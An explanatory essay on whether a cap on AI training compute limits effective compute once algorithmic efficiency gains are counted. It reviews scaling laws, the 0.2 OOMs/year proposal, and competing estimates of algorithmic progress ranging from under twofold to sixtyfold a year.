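# Algorithmic efficiency gains under a cap on training compute

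## What does a cap on training compute limit, and what is effective compute?

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A cap on training compute is a law, or an agreement between companies or countries, that limits how many FLOP a developer may use to train one model. People who want to slow AI development find such caps attractive because the chips that do the arithmetic are physical objects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres and count the chips.

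However, compute alone does not determine how good a model is, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate for language models, which is that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of about three each year. A cap on FLOP does not limit this saving, and "effective compute" is the measure that accounts for it.

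### Counting operations

For a standard language model, two numbers give a good approximation of training compute. One is N, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model. The other is D, the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the text that the model processes during training. The formula is

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

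*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times as much, to train a model with 405 billion parameters.

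The compute that counts towards a model's total depends partly on how the rule is written. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models above a compute threshold, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts towards it. Pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text) counts, as do fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. But developers may leave out exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, so experiments that reduce the compute needed to train the next model do not count towards that model's total.

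### What a scaling law says

Developers spend so much on compute because its effect is fairly predictable. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's loss falls as parameters, data and compute grow. Loss here means pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In words, the law is that every tenfold increase in compute buys a further improvement, and that each improvement is smaller than the last. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote it as

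L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite model, and the term with D is the penalty for having finite data. The constants a, b, α and β come from fitting the curve to many training runs. (The original paper has capitals for the first two; small letters keep A free for another use below.)

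The published constants were slightly wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a plot and got E = 1.82, a = 482, α = 0.348, b = 2085 and β = 0.366. With these values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.97. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, would lower it to about 1.92. Only the part of the loss above 1.82 can shrink, and that part falls by a third. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since the standard error on b is more than half of b.

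The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey advised by an expert panel from over 30 countries, describes scaling laws as empirical patterns that may break down beyond the observed range. It adds that these laws predict technical measures such as loss, but usefulness or economic value may not rise as smoothly.

### Effective compute

Suppose now that another team reaches a loss of 1.92 with no more than Chinchilla's original 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the older methods that result would have taken ten times as much. The new methods therefore have an efficiency multiplier, written A, of ten relative to the old ones, and the team's effective compute is

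A × C = 10 × (5.9 × 10²³) = 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In general, A is the factor by which today's methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, relative to the methods of a chosen reference year. Effective compute is the physical compute someone would need to reach the same performance with the reference year's methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines effective compute in nearly the same way and estimates that it grows more than tenfold a year from pretraining alone.

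Chinchilla is a good example of a gain in A. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks, although an inspector counting FLOP would have found no difference between the two training runs. Ho and colleagues calculate that dividing the compute budget this way, instead of by the earlier rule of thumb, cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time.

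Improvements in data also belong in A. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the model's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale, with an architecture close to that of its predecessors. One change was a larger token vocabulary, which lets each token represent more text, so the model processes more text with the same compute.

A may not be a single number, because the gain from a new method can depend on the scale of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain as a function f(C), where the new method with C/f(C) of compute matches the old method with C. If f grows with C, a multiplier measured on small models will understate the gain on large ones. A × C is therefore exact only at a stated scale, and any claim about how fast A is rising also depends on scale, even if none is mentioned.

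### Chips, budgets and algorithms

Reports that AI is "getting cheaper" often fail to distinguish between developments that have different effects under a cap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates them. The price and speed of chips determine how many FLOP a developer gets per dollar, and algorithms determine how much performance the developer gets from those FLOP.

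Better chips act on the step from dollars to FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, the performance that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. A cap in FLOP already neutralises this. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a chip at half the price makes the permitted run cheaper and no larger. (A cap in dollars would be another matter.)

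Bigger budgets have contributed more than better chips to the growth of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold gain from chips gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports. The cap also stops bigger budgets from increasing the compute used in the run it covers, though a developer can still spend leftover money on experiments.

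Better algorithms and data improve the last step, from FLOP to performance, which a cap in FLOP does not directly limit. A developer at the cap can adopt every new method and train a better model each year with the same number of FLOP. The same methods also let smaller developers, who may be far below the cap, reach what was recently frontier performance.

### Fixed ceilings and growth caps

A cap can be a fixed ceiling, which no training run may ever exceed, or a growth cap, which rises on a schedule. Scher and Thiergart examine how countries could verify an agreement of the first type, in which total training compute must stay under an agreed threshold, and they list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties. Once developers reach a fixed ceiling, C stops growing and any further rise in effective compute has to come from A. Under a growth cap, both C and A can rise.

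*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most concrete proposal for a growth cap. An OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten. The post proposes that humanity should "limit the growth rate of machine learning training runs" to below 0.2 OOMs a year from 2020 until 2050. It offers this as a shared goal, like the 2°C climate target, and leaves the choice of policy open. Since 10^0.2 is about 1.58, the largest permitted run would grow by 58% a year, doubling every 18 months and increasing a hundredfold each decade.

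The post starts the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP on 1 January 2022. It uses a past date because starting the schedule on the day of an agreement would give anyone who wanted a looser limit a reason to stall. The limit for year Y is 10 to the power 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022) FLOP, which is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 2026.

Real training runs exceeded this schedule long ago. The post estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained with 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

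| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Target's limit for that year | When the limit reaches that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | March 2029 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | late 2029 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | mid-2035 |

Even a schedule that started from today's largest runs would sharply slow the growth of training compute. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. At that pace, it would grow a hundredfold in under three years, whereas the target spreads that increase over ten. Over five years, the target allows a tenfold increase, compared with about three thousandfold on the current trend.

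The post is less clear about what should grow by only 58% a year. The target's wording doesn't name a measure, but the post suggests one, the "effective training footprint". This is the total FLOP spent on a model since its parameters were random, including the FLOP behind any earlier model it builds on, adjusted for major algorithmic innovations. If an innovation divides the FLOP needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses it is multiplied by the same factor. The adjusted footprint is essentially effective compute. Yet the post's starting point, growth trend and GPT-4 comparison all use physical FLOP. A cap on physical compute, C, would let it grow by 58% a year. If the cap instead applies to effective compute, A × C, and algorithmic efficiency, A, triples each year, then C has to shrink by almost half every year. In what follows, "the 0.2 OOMs/year target"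 means the limit on physical compute, as in the post's own table.

One commenter on the post had a different worry and wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If permitted runs grow more slowly than hardware improves, unused capacity builds up (a "compute overhang"), and someone who breaks the limit can easily train a model far beyond everyone else's. Another commenter pointed out that a limit that doubles every 18 months already outpaces Moore's law, and the first agreed. The margin is thin, though. The limit would grow 1.58-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Moore's law also seems the wrong comparison while spending is rising. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.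 Most of those chips might serve users rather than sit idle, but a developer who decided to ignore the limit could use them for training.

### The question

Limits on the pace of AI became an active policy question in the summer of 2026. In a July open letter, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI's growing role in building its successors had drastically sped up progress, and called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

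A cap on training compute is an obvious candidate for such a limit because outsiders can at least try to check it. But the cap applies only to training compute, C, while the capability of the resulting models depends on something closer to effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency. A is usually estimated to grow about threefold a year, faster than the 1.58-fold growth that the target would permit in C. Under what conditions, if any, does a cap on the growth of training compute bound effective compute?

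## How was the figure of threefold a year obtained?

The figure comes from a statistical analysis of published results, not from experiments. Ho and colleagues collected the scores of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much of the improvement came from models growing larger and training on more text. They attributed the rest to better algorithms and data. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8, or roughly three, each year.

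### The data

Comparing models across eleven years requires a test that researchers used throughout that period. Ho and colleagues chose three collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, an older set of newspaper text. The score is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

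"Algorithmic progress in language models" covers over 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers. The researchers ran the tests themselves for 25. Only 231 of the models had the score, publication date, parameter count and training data size that the analysis needed. The researchers kept at most three of these per paper, because near-identical models from one team would have made the result look more certain than it was.

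### A scaling law with a date in it

The analysis starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Ho and colleagues replace the number of parameters, N, with "effective parameters", and the number of training tokens, D, with "effective data". Both grow exponentially with the date, even if N and D stay the same:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

L = E + a/(N_eff)^α + b/(D_eff)^β

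Here t is the number of years since a reference year. The rates g_N and g_D measure how fast algorithms improve the use of parameters and of data. If g_D is 0.9, for example, a training set of a given size is as useful as one e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as large was a year earlier. The other symbols mean the same as in the original law, where α and β determine how quickly the two penalties shrink as the model and its data grow.

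A halving time follows in two steps. Effective data doubles when e^(g_D × t) equals 2, which takes ln 2/g_D years, where ln 2 is about 0.693. And since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff, so the two growth rates add up. The efficiency multiplier A therefore grows as e^((g_N + g_D) × t), and the time in which it doubles is

T = ln 2/(g_N + g_D)

This is also the time in which the physical compute needed for a fixed performance halves.

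For example, in the first version of the paper, from March 2024, the fitted yearly decline in the data penalty is 0.036 and the fitted exponent β is 0.040. Dividing the first by the second gives a g_D of 0.90. The same division for parameters, 0.004/0.068, gives a g_N of 0.06. The sum is 0.96, so A grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year and doubles in 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, the median over many refits to random resamples of the data.

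Nearly all of the gain in this example comes through data, but the split between data and parameters is not robust. Across the resamples, a higher rate for parameters goes with a lower rate for data, and only their sum is reasonably stable. Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors, noted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters.

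The equation above is one of about 90 variants that Ho and colleagues tried. They compared the variants by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting the equation to the others and checking how well it predicted the missing one. Their preferred variant has separate values of a and b for each test but shares the exponents and rates of progress across all three. It accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. It also sets E to zero, because they could not estimate E precisely from the data. In the later version of the paper, putting E back changed the halving time only from 6.1 to 5.4 months.

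### From months to a yearly factor

A halving time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/T). For eight months that is 2^1.5, or 2.8.

The confidence intervals convert in the same way. The abstract of the first version gives a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. The second interval is far wider, even though a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one.

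Ho and colleagues give two reasons in an appendix. They reviewed the data again and corrected errors, and they changed how they pooled the estimates from different variants of the equation. They first pooled the ten best-performing fits, which could include the same equation several times with different settings. In the later version they took one fit for each form of the equation, so that the pool better reflected uncertainty about which form is right.

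A third reason is that the first abstract gives the interval for the preferred variant alone, and the second gives the one for the pool.

| Version | Estimate | Median halving time | Yearly factor | Interval in months | Interval as yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Preferred variant | 8.4 months | 2.7 | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| First version | Pool of ten best fits | 7.8 months | 2.9 | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 1.6 to 256 |
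| NeurIPS version | Preferred variant | 6.1 months | 3.9 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 2.1 to 12 |
| NeurIPS version | Pool of equation forms | 7.5 months | 3.0 | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) | 1.4 to 133 |

The pooled estimate was already very uncertain in March 2024, but the headline did not show it. Epoch AI, where most of the authors worked, still gives the narrower range of 5 to 14 months in its summary for general readers. The preferred variant did become less certain, with its 95% interval widening from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8 months, almost entirely at the fast end.

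The fast end of the range is less alarming than it looks, because converting halving times to yearly factors magnifies small differences between short halving times. Going from four months to two raises the yearly factor from 8 to 64, whereas going from 22 months to 20 barely changes it. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of the fastest rates. The slow end is more credible. At 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would add slightly less to effective compute than the 1.58-fold growth in physical compute that the 0.2 OOMs/year target allows.

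### Scaling, algorithms and the transformer

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress contributed a factor of about 22,000 to effective compute between 2014 and 2023. This corresponds to 14.4 halvings over nine years, at a halving time of 7.5 months. Physical training compute grew roughly a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Physical compute accounted for around three-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

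Ho and colleagues rightly describe this extrapolation as naive. They did not observe a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, anywhere in their data. The result is also extremely sensitive to the halving time. A halving time of 22.5 months, the slow end of the interval, would give only 28-fold over the same nine years. When they looked directly for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, they found halving times of 11.7 months for one reference model and 16.6 months for another. These are equivalent to 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold a year, well below the headline figure of threefold. But they did not rely on this method, because each trend is based on a handful of models and, in the first version, the result varied by a factor of 2.5 with the choice of reference model.

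A separate calculation divides the improvement in performance between scale and algorithms. It uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. By this measure, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithms' share shrinks over time, from about 32% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2018 transformer to about 13% between that transformer and DeepMind's Gopher in 2021. Tamay Besiroglu, the other lead author, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the team's preferred explanation was that algorithms had improved at a roughly constant rate while compute grew much faster, and that they did not take the decline as a sign of slowing innovation.

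The same announcement includes comments from Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who did not work on the paper. He expected compute to supply most of the progress as long as budgets grew at least fourfold a year, but thought that algorithms "could make up the majority of progress" if the growth of investment slowed. A cap would impose much the same slowdown. But the prediction depends on algorithms improving at a similar pace without the growth in compute, and the data contain no period that could be used to test this.

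Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect of the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all large language models since. They added a term to the equation that lowers the loss of every transformer by a fixed proportion, and the best fit was a reduction of 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows in the fitted equation, an older design would need 9.6 times the compute to match that reduction, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. This is about 23% of the total gain from algorithms on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The threefold figure may therefore be an average over long stretches of minor improvement and a few jumps.

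Estimates for individual innovations are less stable than the overall rate. For example, the twofold to fourfold saving from Chinchilla's division of compute comes from the first version of the paper. The NeurIPS version lowers it to 1.25-fold at the scale of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and 1.6-fold at the scale of PaLM (Google, 2022).

### Problems of measurement

The three tests are old, and researchers have changed how they run them over the years. Splitting words into fragments lowered the perplexity of one early model by about 30% with no change to its design. Longer contexts also help, because they let a model see more of the preceding text when it predicts the next token. The yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was roughly 10–60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. Some of the apparent progress could therefore come from changes in how the tests were run.

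Ho and colleagues checked several of these possibilities. Adding a term for vocabulary size gave a halving time of 5.5 months. About 85% of the models had trained on a test's training text but not on its test questions, and using only those models gave 5.7 months. Both are close to the main fit's 6.1 months. They also argue that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, which is too much for a year's drift in testing practice to plausibly explain.

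The definition of training data made a much larger difference. The main analysis counts each distinct token once, even if the model passes over the same text many times. Counting every pass instead gives a median halving time of 3.0 months, with an interval from under one month to 22 months. Ho and colleagues prefer the first definition because a model learns less and less from repeated passes, and some papers report between 100 and 1,000 of them. Their choice seems sensible, but counting every pass would raise the estimate from fourfold a year to sixteenfold.

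The figure also covers only pretraining, measured by how well models predict text. It leaves out later improvements, such as fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason step by step. The team excluded models that look up text while answering, and models made by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Ho told MIT CSAIL that the approach does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics. The data end in 2023, before developers began releasing reasoning models in late 2024. Threefold a year is thus an estimate for pretraining up to 2023, though people often quote it as the rate for the whole field.

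### Date or scale?

The equation assumes that efficiency depends on the date alone and grows at a steady exponential rate. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate was steady by letting it change once, at the start of 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020. Only the change in 2017 showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they had too little data to detect a modest change in either direction.

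The dependence on the date is harder to defend. Developers adopted better algorithms and larger training runs during the same years, so the data contain few cases where one changed without the other. The paper lists this among its limitations. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how it could distort the result. The equation gives every developer the same efficiency in a given year, which is plainly false, and developers choose how much data and compute to use based partly on how good their algorithms are.

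If developers with better algorithms feel less need for huge datasets, the models trained on the most data will tend to have weaker algorithms. Extra data then appears to help less than it does, and the estimate of β comes out too low. The rate of progress is the yearly decline in the data penalty divided by β, so an estimate of β that is too low makes progress look too fast.

Estimates of β suggest that this may have happened. Controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays fixed, give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues get about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap implies that they overstate the growth rate ninefold. Dividing the growth rate behind a 2.8-fold yearly gain by nine leaves a gain of only about 12% a year.

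Whitfill presents the factor of nine as preliminary, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. The method could instead understate progress if the developers with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when better algorithms went with smaller datasets, and as 16.5% when they went with larger ones. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the low β and attributed it to the range of their data, which makes it hard to tell competing scaling laws apart. That explanation may be correct, but it does not remove the problem Whitfill describes. Ho now calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

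In Epoch AI's 2026 article, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, including post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025.

The confusion of date with scale is the most serious weakness in the threefold figure when it is applied to a cap on training compute. Flaws in the tests make the estimate less certain with or without a cap. But Ho and colleagues drew their data from years in which training compute doubled about every six months, and a cap would restrict that growth while researchers kept looking for better methods. If some gains appear only in larger runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, the equation still attributes them to the passing of time. Threefold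 a year would then be too high for a developer whose runs had stopped growing. The figure also leaves out post-training improvements, which tends to make it too low, because a developer at the cap could still use them.

The estimate also comes from training runs much smaller than those a cap would limit. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The 2026 limit under the 0.2 OOMs/year target is about 600 times the top of that range, and Grok 4's training compute was about 50,000 times it. Applying the threefold figure to runs of that size means assuming that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute there as they did in models thousands of times smaller.

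## Why do other estimates run from under twofold to sixtyfold a year?

The estimates differ partly because the data are poor, but mainly because the estimates do not all measure the same quantity. Most describe how quickly the training compute needed for an existing capability falls. A few describe how much models improve at fixed training compute, and some describe how quickly AI gets cheaper to use. People call all of these "algorithmic progress", although the rates can differ greatly in the same year and a cap on training compute affects them differently.

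### Catch-up and fixed-budget progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Fixed-budget progress is the yearly rise in the best capability developers can reach with a fixed amount of training compute.

One comparison can sometimes give both fixed-budget progress and the efficiency gain. Epoch AI compared GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and that improvement is fixed-budget progress. Epoch AI then used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed for the same result. This gave an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

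This conversion works only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every level of capability, which distillation does not do. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the larger language model BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. That is a catch-up gain of more than thirtyfold from a single technique, excluding the compute used to train the teacher. But the student mostly learns what its teacher can already do. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not produce a better model at 10²⁵ FLOP.

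A developer that already trains at the cap and has the best model has nobody to catch up with, so how much its next model improves depends on fixed-budget progress. Catch-up progress determines how fast capabilities spread to developers with less compute, including those whose training runs are too small for a regulator to notice. At threefold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁴ after about four years. At sixtyfold, the same drop would take less than fourteen months.

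MIRI, the source of the sixtyfold figure, makes much the same distinction and applies its figure only to catch-up. It expects catch-up to be faster for several reasons besides distillation. For example, once one company reaches a capability, its rivals know it is possible and may also learn how it was done.

### Both kinds of progress on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated both quantities from the same data. A single benchmark is little use for this, because the leading models soon answer nearly everything correctly. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's capability, S, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute, C:

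S = k × ln C + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. With C unchanged, capability can rise only through b, so fixed-budget progress is the yearly increase in b, written Δb. For catch-up progress, the same increase lets a developer reach the same S with ln C lower by Δb/k, which means dividing the compute by e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. Only three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. Fixed-budget progress is therefore about 0.3 units a year, and catch-up progress is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

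The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, with growth in compute supplying the rest. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the models would have improved a little more than half as fast on constant training compute. The paper also relates capability to the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. By that formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies task length by 7.6, and a gain of 0.3 units multiplies it by three. Both comparisons assume that algorithms would have improved just as fast without larger training runs.

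The catch-up estimate ranges from no gain to fiftyfold a year. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, because a small change in k has a large effect on e^(Δb/k). The Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a gain of about twentyfold a year, whereas the Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold gain. The matching fixed-budget figures, 0.40 and 0.26 units, are much closer together. Fixed-budget progress therefore seems to be better measured, though its overall range of 0.1 to 0.5 units is still wide.

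Estimates also depend on the choice of models. Some developers reach the top of the capability scale by using more compute than anyone else, and their models may not be especially efficient. When Ho, Denain and colleagues instead followed the models with the highest b at each date, their estimate of catch-up progress rose to ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This version is arguably closer to what would happen under a fixed ceiling, where nobody could get ahead with a larger run.

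They also tried to estimate both rates directly from the data. For catch-up, they grouped models with similar capability and tracked the smallest amount of training compute in each group over time. The median rate was about tenfold a year, but individual groups ranged from twofold to 400-fold. For fixed-budget progress, they compared models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a chosen level, and found a median of 0.4 units a year. The rate was 0.2 to 0.4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.2 at around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though the higher figure came from only three models.

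The researchers trust these direct estimates less than the equation. Comparing two models directly can give an implausible rate of progress. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

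The models in these comparisons also had larger models to learn from, which a developer at a worldwide cap would not have. The main analysis leaves out models known to be distilled, but companies often do not disclose distillation. Including the known ones changed the estimate only slightly, to about fivefold a year instead of sixfold. Either distillation affects the overall trend less than DistilBERT suggests, or the data already included many undisclosed distilled models.

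### The sixtyfold estimate

Aaron Scher, who carried out MIRI's analysis, measured catch-up progress directly. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score threshold (5 points, 10 points and so on), he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the rate at which the necessary compute fell.

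The median slope was 16-fold a year. Scher's average, which weighted each threshold by his subjective judgement of its reliability, was 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title. The halving time is about three months at the median rate and two months at the average, compared with eight months for the older threefold figure.

The higher number depends heavily on one threshold. At 45 points, the line runs through six models released within seven months and gives a rate of 30,000-fold a year. Without that threshold, the weighted average falls from 57-fold to 25-fold. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which by Scher's estimate reached the same level with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that this difference does not mean algorithms improved tenfold in a week.

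Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were responsible for the results. He argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made later models look efficient by comparison. Scher repeated the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim.

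Shah still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, but he agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The two made similar forecasts of how much less compute a model would need a year later to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and Shah about 13-fold.

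Small models account for much of the catch-up. At 25 points, for example, the line begins with Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), and one of the models that determine its slope a year later is EXAONE 4.0 (1.2 billion). Scher deliberately included distilled models, reasoning that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. That seems right for catch-up, since anyone trying to reach a capability with less compute will use whatever help is available. But including them makes 16- to 60-fold a poor guide to how fast the efficiency multiplier, A, would grow for a developer at the cap, who has no larger model to imitate.

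Part of the saving in training compute is also offset by a higher cost of use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about fortyfold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and Scher found that it cost more to run. A cap on training compute would leave developers free to make this trade.

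### Falling prices

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models. They multiplied archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

Lower profit margins and better chips explain part of this fall. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware. This left a factor of 3.2 a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 3.3 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

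Both are close to the older threefold figure, but they measure the efficiency of inference (running a finished model) rather than training. Training efficiency can even fall as inference efficiency rises, because developers often use extra training compute to train small models on far more text than would be optimal, so that the finished model needs less compute to run. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Counting all open-weight models, and not only those that offered the best value, lowers the factor on GPQA Diamond to 0.85, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse.

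Cheaper inference still matters under a cap on training compute, because it lets developers run more copies of a model or have each copy reason for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues adjusted GPQA Diamond scores for the cost of running the test, the scores rose only about half as fast. The other half of the rise coincided with higher spending on inference, which a cap on training compute does not restrict.

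Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools the GPQA estimate with three estimates of training efficiency and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so inference efficiency was the right measure, and the training estimates served as a check on thin data. The pooled figure is less useful for a cap on training compute because it mixes training and inference efficiency.

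Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". He was arguing that DeepSeek's cheap new model was in line with an existing trend. He said that AI companies regularly find innovations he called "compute multipliers", which are often about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold.

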